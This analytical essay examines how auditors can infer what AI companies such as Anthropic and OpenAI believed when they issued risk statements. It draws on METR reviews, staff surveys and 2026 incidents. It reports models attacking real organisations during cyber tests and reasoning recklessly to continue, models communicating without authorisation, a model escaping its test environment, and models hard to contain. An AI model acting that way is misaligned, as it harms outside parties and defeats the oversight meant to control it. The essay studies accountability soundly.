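"None of them believed it" is true of every group, but few people would call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage.

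Taken at face value, the first round of answers implied a fairly high average probability that the model could replace a junior researcher. If the five who answered differently each meant at least 50%, the average for all sixteen was at least about 16% (5 × 50 ÷ 16), even if the other eleven meant 0%. The chance of catastrophe would be lower, since much else would have to go wrong first. But Anthropic had based its "very low" rating on the model's limited capabilities alone, so it could not cite those further steps without making a new argument.

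METR also doubted that the argument would work even if the staff were right. It thought a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

The small sample is a separate problem. Suppose 17% of a large staff think the model meets the threshold. The chance that a random sample of 16 includes none of them is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5%. So even if all sixteen had clearly answered "no", the survey could rule out only dissent above about 17%, with 95% confidence. Leaving out the person who did not answer raises that limit to 18%, and counting them as a dissenter raises it to 26%. To lower the limit to 5%, Anthropic would have needed to survey 59 people and find no dissenters.

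These figures are valid only for a random sample, and Anthropic chose its sixteen respondents deliberately. Some of its earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users, so this time it included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles to get a more representative group. This may have given a better picture of ordinary staff, but the heaviest users may know more about what a model can do. When a company picks the respondents, an outsider can't calculate how far their answers differ from everyone else's.

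A larger sample would show more precisely how many staff dissent, but the answer options would be just as coarse. If a thousand people each put the chance at 40%, they would all still tick "under 50%".

### Questions and follow-ups that favour one answer

Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. It had good reason to contact them, because they may have misread the question, but people who ticked "unlikely" may have misread it too.

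Suppose four of the sixteen staff think the model meets the threshold and twelve don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the opposite answer. Six people then tick "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, the three correct their answers and it reports three believers. It misses the fourth, who ticked "unlikely" by mistake. Following up only with people who ticked "likely" can lower the reported number of believers but never raise it, so the company should have contacted all sixteen or none.

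METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had seen only summaries of the five conversations, and nothing in them suggested strong pressure, so it classed this as a minor issue.

The wording may have influenced staff as well. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, one of the tiers in its safety policy. It told staff at the start that their answers would be one of its main inputs in ruling that level in or out. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor people towards understating what the model could do. Employees who were already worried might have exaggerated because they knew their answers would affect the ruling, but the phrase "we don't expect" would only encourage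 understatement.

### Why METR still agreed

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

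Later evidence can show that Anthropic was right about the model, but not that it had good grounds in February.

The survey is also better evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do than of what Anthropic believed. Anthropic asked the sixteen because they had used the model, not because they had a say in the rating. To apply Lackey's Group Agent Account, an auditor would need to know how many of the people who settled the rating thought the risk was very low, and why. Anthropic did acknowledge in the same section that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for this threat.

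### METR's closer look in autumn 2026

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report that autumn. In the October review, which covered the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

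The November review covered automated research again, but Anthropic had changed its threshold since February. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company would reach the new threshold when AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic wrote in August that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR got a factor of 1.97 using the company's private numbers.

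METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic intended as an early warning.

"Less than a factor of 2" has the same weakness as "under 50%", because it is true of both 1.2 and 1.97. Such estimates are also uncertain. METR's best guess for October was a factor of about 2, but it thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. A regulator who had read "1.97, with a wide margin of error" would have known that the company might already have crossed its threshold.

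Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the line, as 80,000 Hours also reports. It based this on the current pace of progress and what it expected from its next models. The filing does not show that the August statement was insincere, because Anthropic had new models and evidence by the time of the filing.

METR based its November findings partly on interviews with Anthropic's researchers and informal polls on Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The company's overall progress had only about doubled.

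Both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster, and the other half, such as waiting for a model to finish training, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it moves about 1.85 times as fast. The staff may also have overestimated their gains. In its review of the February report, METR doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work, because of its experience with controlled trials.

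### What outsiders could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what METR found over 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

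Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and might give rivals a roadmap. The concern about rivals is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the danger METR was assessing. Still, the public cannot see the redacted evidence and has to trust METR's reading of it.

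In October 2026 Anthropic also announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. McCandlish described the 11-week assessment as separate from this arrangement, and Jurkovic and colleagues did their review without it. The table compares METR's four ways of working with the company.

| METR's work | What it could learn from staff | Anthropic's control over publication |
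|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | The survey questions and results, and summaries of the five follow-ups | It could veto or redact, and did neither |
| October review | Nothing directly, because METR used only the internal report | It could veto or redact, and did neither |
| 11-week assessment | Interviews and informal polls | It could redact, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
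| Embedded assessors | Whatever an employee-like role lets them see and hear | It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto |

METR learned the most about Anthropic from the assessment that is hardest for outsiders to check. Access and openness may often conflict like this, because a company has more reason to redact a review when the reviewers have seen more of its secrets.

An embedded assessor could avoid some of the survey's faults by talking to people the company had not selected and hearing disagreements before anyone had prepared an answer. But assessors who work beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions or soften criticism to keep their access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. Taking no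 payment reduces the financial pressure on METR, but it still depends on the companies' cooperation.

An auditing organisation's official position can differ from its members' opinions, just as the audited company's can. METR's team disagreed somewhat about the findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' research, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Her claim is stronger than METR's official "plausible", but METR was describing the models of mid-July and Cotra was writing in November, so both could be right.

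### Why staff may give a misleading picture

Employees may fear that they will lose a promotion or their job if they answer frankly. Anthropic could tell who had given which answer in its survey, since it wrote to five of the respondents. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that another employee, David Robinson, resigned in protest. Whatever the reasons for the firings, the researchers' colleagues may have become more careful about what they said. Fear usually pushes people towards the official view, but at a company that prides itself on caution, some may be more afraid of sounding complacent.

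The people who leak or resign are not a random sample of staff. Imagine a company with 1,000 staff, of whom 100 are alarmed about safety. If a fifth of the alarmed staff speak publicly and only 1% of the others do, the public will hear from 20 alarmed people and 9 others. Alarmed staff will make up about 69% of those who speak but only 10% of the company. Press reports of staff alarm can therefore overstate how common it is.

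Resignations also change the results of later surveys. If 50 of the 100 alarmed staff leave, the alarmed share of the remaining staff falls to about 5%. The company could then truthfully report that its staff had become more confident, although nobody had changed their mind.

Staff who choose to speak out can still be reliable witnesses to what they saw. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, and so knew directly how the company wrote them. An auditor should take Robinson's testimony seriously but not infer from it how many others at OpenAI agreed.

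Selective participation in a study can also hide a large effect. In trials of how much AI speeds up programmers, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR therefore thought its trials probably underestimated the benefit. A staff survey can similarly miss the strongest opinions if the busiest or most worried people do not reply.

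Loyalty can affect what staff believe as well as what they say. Someone who joined a developer because it promised to be careful has a motive to see its precautions as adequate, because otherwise they are helping to build something dangerous. They may also have a financial motive if they own shares. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's efforts to maintain a safety culture, but describes meeting staff who were confident of muddling through because they thought the company was better run than its rivals. Such people may be sincere, in which case promising them anonymity would not change their answers.

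Most employees also see only part of the company. A programmer may know how well a model writes code but not whether it can plan a research project. Some of the staff Anthropic surveyed in February had worked partly with earlier versions of Opus 4.6. The survey also asked respondents to forecast what the model could do with better tools, and METR was especially sceptical of such forecasts from people who had not used a model for long.

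Secondhand reports of what a company thinks are even weaker evidence. Suppose a campaigner for an international AI treaty says that a developer's leaders privately support one. Her contacts there probably agree with her more than most of their colleagues do, because shared views often bring such people together. They may also exaggerate their support to stay on good terms with her. She has reasons to believe them, since donors are more likely to fund work that seems to be persuading a powerful company.

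An auditor has less reason to doubt outsiders who say that a company disagrees with them, though they may exaggerate the disagreement to win over the company's opponents. In either case, the auditor should ask whom the outsiders spoke to, what exactly they heard, and whether those people had any say in the company's position, since a view popular among staff may have little influence on directors.

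### Inferring what the company believed

To find out what a company believed when it made a statement, an auditor should first turn the statement into a question that people can answer with a number. People interpret "Is the risk low?" differently, so asking "What is the chance that this model contributes to more than 50 deaths within a year?" leaves less room for misunderstanding, though the answers will still be rough.

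Next, the auditor should list the operative members, using records of who drafted, reviewed and approved the statement. The auditor should finish the list before hearing anyone's opinion, so that nobody can choose members to get a certain result. If there are only twenty or so, the auditor can ask them all and avoid sampling error. Other employees can serve as witnesses to what the tests found or what someone said in a meeting, but their opinions should not count towards the company's belief.

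Someone from outside the company should question staff in private and ask everyone the same follow-up questions. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar suggestion about Anthropic's claims that AI makes its staff more productive. Redwood wants Anthropic to define its terms precisely, to publish both its institutional view and the views of key individuals such as Jared Kaplan, and ideally to have a third party question employees, managers and leaders and report the results.

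The auditor should also ask people why they gave their estimate, in case their reasons conflict, and what they think their colleagues would say, in case several doubters each think they are alone.

Privacy is hard to guarantee in a small group, where a manager may recognise a person from a single remark. Survey researchers sometimes protect privacy by having each respondent secretly toss a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. If 65% answer "yes", the auditor can subtract the 50% due to heads and double the remainder to estimate that 30% would truthfully answer "yes". The typical error is about 5 percentage points with 400 people but about 24 with sixteen, so the method is useful for a whole workforce but nearly useless for a board.

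Auditors should record both when a person gave an answer and when they held the beliefs it describes. An employee interviewed in November may honestly misremember what they thought in August, especially if they have since seen alarming results. Messages and notes from August are therefore better evidence than memory. Auditors should also check that the definitions have not changed. An auditor who missed the change of threshold between Anthropic's February and August reports, for instance, would wrongly conclude that the company had answered the same question in both.

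Finally, the auditor should compare the answers with earlier drafts and with what the company decided. METR received an internal review of the February report, and such reviews can reveal objections that the published version leaves out. If the wording became more reassuring between drafts, the auditor should find out who changed it and what reason they gave at the time. New test results would be a good reason, but not a request from the communications office to sound more confident.

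Suppose an auditor follows these steps at the ten-person company, where the regulator understands "low" to mean a chance below 1%. Three of the signatories and all nine directors say they put the chance at 0.5% when the company sent the letter, and the other seven signatories say they put it at 3%. Twelve of the nineteen thought the risk was low, but the average estimate was 1.4%, which is above the regulator's threshold. The auditor should report the full set of answers, because both of these findings are true.

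The auditor then finds an earlier draft in which the safety team wrote "moderate", and learns that a manager changed this to "low" the day before the directors received it. This supports the directors' claim that they were sincere, and the manager now has to explain the change. If "moderate" had appeared in the directors' copies, the auditor would have good reason to doubt what they now say they believed.

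## Cases where AI developers' statements and staff views diverged

Outsiders who study a real AI developer usually have only its published statements, remarks by a few of its staff, and whatever it later admits, whereas the auditor in the invented example could read every draft and question everyone. Several times in 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to contradict their employers, though on a closer reading some of their remarks were consistent with the companies' statements.

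### Anthropic's reply to Congress

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests. In each test, Anthropic had told a model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments, had left it connected to the internet.

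Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model), mainly because the models' written reasoning had mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It added that the distinction was not perfectly sharp.

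On 10 August Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other members of Congress sent Anthropic 17 questions. In one, they challenged that reason. Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour, so they asked whether the company had tested the models' stated belief in any other way.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. According to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms of the company appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Casar (2026) quoted other parts of the reply in a second letter on 2 September. In them, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was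 still in a simulation". The company also mentioned follow-up experiments but revealed little about their results. Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released the logs.

By then Anthropic had changed its explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". On 9 September it published a full assessment, in which it judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

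| Date in 2026 | Statement | Cause that Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Public post | Mainly an operational failure |
| 24 August | Reply to members of Congress | The misconfiguration, not misaligned goals |
| 31 August | Public post | An operational failure and two alignment problems, with the investigation unfinished |
| 9 September | Public assessment | Misaligned behaviour, which the misconfiguration allowed to reach real systems |

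Anthropic found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. To test what lay behind the models' written reasoning, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Given clearer evidence that the environment was real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm but went on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

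In its July post, Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model stopped once it realised that its target was real. In the experiments, Anthropic also reran that model from points in the same transcript. The model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped in the original run by luck.

Calvin wrote that Anthropic later "walked back" the letter, but the company's clearest retraction concerns the July post. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, reportedly called the sentence in the letter a mistake that did not reflect the company's best understanding, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. These were public remarks, not a correction sent to the 22 people who had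 asked the questions. Casar did know of the 31 August post, because he cited it in his second letter.

One could defend the phrase "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" as literally true, since a model can pursue its assigned goal recklessly. In September Anthropic still found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, and still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet. But a member of Congress who had asked whether this was an alignment failure would naturally take the answer to be no. On Marsili's account, which separates a company's explicit claims from the impressions it creates, this defence would reduce the charge from lying to misleading. On Lackey's account, Anthropic may have asserted that there was no alignment failure, if that is what the letter's writers meant to convey.

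#### Revision or insincerity?

Whether the reply was sincere depends on what Anthropic believed on 24 August, not on what it concluded later. The case that Anthropic honestly changed its mind is fairly strong. The reply repeated the position of the July post, Anthropic had new experiments to justify the change, and it published the contrary findings itself. Suppose a sincere company would publish such findings within 16 days 50% of the time, and a company that had deliberately deceived Congress would do so 10% of the time. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should then put the chance of deliberate deception at about 17%.

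That calculation assumes that the people who wrote to Congress controlled what the researchers published. If policy staff drafted the letter and the researchers would have published regardless, the publication is much weaker evidence of what the drafters thought.

Some facts count against Anthropic. Its post blaming two alignment problems came only a week after the letter. For that post, Anthropic had trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, to test whether such flaws had contributed to the incidents. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. Few teams could plan, run and write up such an experiment in a week, so some researchers were probably taking an alignment explanation seriously when the letter went out.

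A hypothesis that researchers are testing is not yet a belief, and even on 31 August Anthropic described its investigation as preliminary. But two weeks before the reply, the members of Congress had pointed out the same weakness that Anthropic later admitted, so whoever drafted the reply had good reason to ask the people running the experiments before telling Congress how to understand the incidents.

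The operative members certainly include whoever approved the letter, and arguably also the alignment researchers, because the question was about alignment. The table shows when the reply would be insincere under each account.

| Account | The reply was insincere if, on 24 August, | What the public evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | most operative members already thought misalignment was a main cause | Unclear, because nobody has published a count |
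| Group Agent Account | a significant share of them thought so, for reasons that fit together | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Joint commitment | the company had already committed itself to the newer view | Probably sincere, because the July position still stood |
| Functional | the company was already planning its work as if misalignment were a main cause | Mixed, because it was testing that explanation and also tightening its security |
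| Hormio's | it contradicted its own experts without a good reason, or ignored evidence it could have obtained | It depends on whether the drafters consulted the researchers |

Even an insincere reply would be a lie in Lackey's sense only if the company also intended to be deceptive. The most useful missing fact is what the alignment researchers had told the letter's approvers by 24 August. If they had reported that misalignment was a main cause, and the approvers believed them but wanted to reassure Congress, the charge of deception would be strong. If the approvers asked and learned that the results were still unclear, the letter was a sincere but overconfident summary. If nobody asked, the letter was careless, and it was also bullshit if nobody cared whether the explanation was right.

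Another claim in the reply would be easier to check, because doing so doesn't require settling what counts as a misaligned goal. According to Casar, Anthropic told the members that the earliest incident occurred in April 2026. That date was wrong. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including those of a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's records should show whether the people who approved the letter already knew about the January incident, and so gave Congress a date they knew was false, or whether Anthropic found it only in the last week of August, which would make the date an honest mistake.

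### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's two claims

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, its official view was still the "low" rating that it had published in August for its current models.

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

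Evan Hubinger, who still led Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger soon posted a clarification, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces. He thought the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had written in the risk report. He was worried about superintelligence that might arise from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Without this clarification, readers could easily conclude that Anthropic was telling regulators one thing while its staff believed another.

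The two claims concern different models, so a person can hold both without contradiction. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 0.1% chance that present models will kill everyone, a 40% chance that recursive self-improvement will produce superintelligence within ten years, and a 30% chance that such a system would then kill everyone. Their total estimate of the risk is about 12%, almost all of it from systems that nobody has built. They can truthfully tell a regulator that the present risk is low and a friend that they fear for humanity.

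Hubinger had drawn this distinction before Coxon's post. In a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models pretty well aligned but said he remained very worried about the future. A month earlier, he had been one of two internal reviewers of the report in which Bowman and colleagues judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be very low.

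Hubinger and Coxon also agreed less closely than "correct" implies. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade, which probably means the next ten years. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2033 could accept Hubinger's estimate and reject Coxon's deadline.

#### Who is "we"?

Hubinger used "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" when giving his estimate. He was replying to a sentence about the people building AI, so "we" most naturally reads as describing their belief, or that of Anthropic's staff, rather than a position the company had adopted. He may have had no authority to announce a company position in that post. If so, on Lackey's account of assertion, the sentence was his own report about a group, and he could have been wrong about how many colleagues agreed with him.

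Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right about seniority, this matters for the Group Agent Account, because senior staff are more likely to be operative members. A survey that found moderate concern across the whole company could then understate how worried its decision-makers were. But Marks was describing a pattern he had noticed, not measured, and he would know the senior staff he worked with better than the rest.

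The shared belief that AI could kill everyone is much easier to attribute than Hubinger's estimate, because someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both say "could". People outside Anthropic held this belief too. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

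In a mild official response, an Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). Amodei was less direct in a television interview that September. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), when Anderson Cooper asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, he turned instead to Coxon, who he said had not mainly been expressing concerns about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost at once. So8res is a critic of the company, but the exchange illustrates how easily a leader can misreport the view of a former employee who is there to correct him. Nobody is in a comparable position to correct what a leader says about the company's own view.

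#### What the accounts make of it

These posts do not show that the "low" rating was a lie on any account of organisational lying, because Hubinger, the only staff member who compared the rating with the larger fear, endorsed both. The rating could still mislead someone who took it as a judgement about Anthropic's whole programme. But Anthropic had said publicly that recursive self-improvement was arriving faster than it expected, so it had not hidden the other half of Hubinger's view.

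Coxon's more serious accusation was that many leaders sound calmer in the press than in private. If an executive told a journalist that extinction was very unlikely but told colleagues it was more likely than not, the executive would have lied. Whether Anthropic had also lied would depend on whether the executive was speaking for it and, on most of the accounts, on what the other operative members thought. On the joint commitment account, fears that the leaders kept private would not count towards what Anthropic believed.

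But people can fear something they believe is unlikely, as a frightened airline passenger may sincerely say that flying is safe. To test Coxon's accusation, an outsider would need to know what a particular executive said in public and in private, how much time passed between the two remarks, and which models and years each was about. Coxon named no executives in that sentence, so nobody can yet compare the remarks.

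### What OpenAI's safety writer and its test logs add

In late September Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that people want to know companies are developing AI safely, and that this starts with what the companies do themselves. She pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused training its most advanced models.

David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, including the one for its model GPT-6 Astra, resigned in October. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz reprints, Robinson agreed with other recently departed staff that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". He thought specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson was not especially worried about human extinction and objected mainly to how OpenAI handled more ordinary dangers.

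The seven signatories at the invented company endorsed a conclusion they thought false. Robinson's position is different, because he did not, in that passage, accuse OpenAI of publishing false findings. Mowshowitz thinks a careful reader can see from the Astra report itself that things are badly wrong. If so, the report matched its lead writer's view of the facts, and the disagreement was over whether OpenAI should have carried on as it did, given those facts.

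Robinson's criticism does not flatly contradict what Bourgeois told reporters either. On Marsili's account, Bourgeois committed OpenAI to the claims that people want safe development and that the company had paused some training, and Robinson could accept both. On Lackey's account, OpenAI may also have asserted that it was developing AI safely, if Bourgeois reasonably intended to convey that. That assertion would conflict with Robinson's view, but it would be a lie only if OpenAI believed otherwise and meant to deceive. Robinson is at most one operative member, so Robinson's view alone would not show that OpenAI believed otherwise.

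Nolan reports that OpenAI told journalists in early September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Casar wrote on 2 September that OpenAI was holding its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. All these statements are consistent if the run that began in August was not the one on hold, or if OpenAI paused it later. Even so, a reader of Bourgeois's answer about the pause might have thought that OpenAI had stopped training its strongest systems. The answer was deliberately misleading only if it gave a false picture and Bourgeois knew that it did. The dates of each pause and restart would show whether the picture was false.

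OpenAI's account of how its models came to attack Hugging Face shows a different kind of divergence. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated it as significant. OpenAI did not disclose the attack until 21 July. California's attorney general alleges that the company assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight.

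If OpenAI gave such an assurance in June, the accounts would disagree about whether the company believed that its controls had failed. On a simple summative account it did not, because very few of its people knew, and it had made no joint commitment to that view. On the Group Agent Account, the answer depends on whether the team that saw the communication counts as operative on containment. Hormio would ask whether the team's members had the job of reporting what they saw. The collective knowledge instruction in the Bank of New England case would go furthest towards attributing knowledge to the company, because it would add what the team knew to what the press office told the public.

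However, the team may not have understood what it had seen, in which case there was little knowledge to add. The missing facts are therefore who saw the traffic in May and what they thought it meant. Messages between team members at the time would be the best evidence. OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress about the attack, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) describes the answer as insufficient, partly because the company did not release its logs.

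Robinson's complaint about culture is relevant even though it does not show that anyone lied. If staff often fail to pass on bad news, a company's spokespeople can sincerely give false assurances for months. Robinson would know whether managers had ever softened the safety reports he drafted. If they had done so without new evidence to justify it, his testimony about that would bear directly on OpenAI's honesty, unlike his view that the industry is careless.

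### The unnamed employees in Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that staff had found these hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

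Anthropic's August rating could remain true even if the company trained a much more dangerous model in the autumn. Anthropic responded that a model can still be dangerous when only the company's own staff use it, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company was telling people that its unreleased models were safe, so their public statements were not far from the views of their worried staff.

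Anonymous sources are well suited to showing that something happened. One well-placed employee may be enough to establish that a model broke out of a test environment, especially with a supporting document. Anonymous sources can also show that a company's staff disagree, since that takes only two people. They are much less useful for showing what the company as a whole believes, because outsiders can't tell how many colleagues share a source's view or whether the source had a say in the company's decisions. A reporter could call 100 alarmed employees "many", but at a company with 5,000 staff they are only 2% of the workforce. Staff who talk to journalists are also not a random sample of their colleagues.

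Several anonymous sources are more convincing than one only if they learned what they report independently. Suppose each source is three times as likely to report a failed test if it happened as if it did not, and a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance it happened. Three independent sources would raise that to about 87%. If all three heard the story from the same colleague, they count as one source and raise it only to about 43%. A newspaper can check whether its sources are independent before publishing, but readers usually cannot.

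A signed letter avoids some of these problems. Nolan describes one from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Outsiders know the text that everyone signed, and they can check whether the named signatories' jobs would make them operative members. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its senior leadership and many of its employees signed a recent letter calling for greater coordination on pacing. But someone can want a coordinated slowdown and still think their own company's present models are safe, so a signature is weak evidence of what they think about a particular risk rating. Some people who agreed with the letter may also have preferred not to sign.

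On a summative account of group belief, an outsider would need a count of the staff or operative members who hold the belief, and the Axios report gives only "many". On the Group Agent Account, it would also matter whether those who think the models unsafe have compatible reasons. Someone who thinks a model deceives its testers and someone who thinks its safeguards are too weak have different but compatible reasons, since both could be right. On the joint commitment account, the debate over internal use suggests that staff have not settled on a common position, although the directors may have. On the functional account, withholding a model could reflect a belief that release would be unsafe, but it could also reflect a shortage of computing power or a wish to keep an advantage.

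A charge of deception would need an official statement that conflicts with the belief. The press replies are poor candidates because neither company claimed that its unreleased models were safe. The summaries of internal-use risk that large developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services would be better candidates. If a developer had written in November that the risk from its internal models was low, an investigator could ask the people who approved that sentence what they had seen in the containment tests and what probability they would have given at the time. Those people may or may not include any of Axios's sources.
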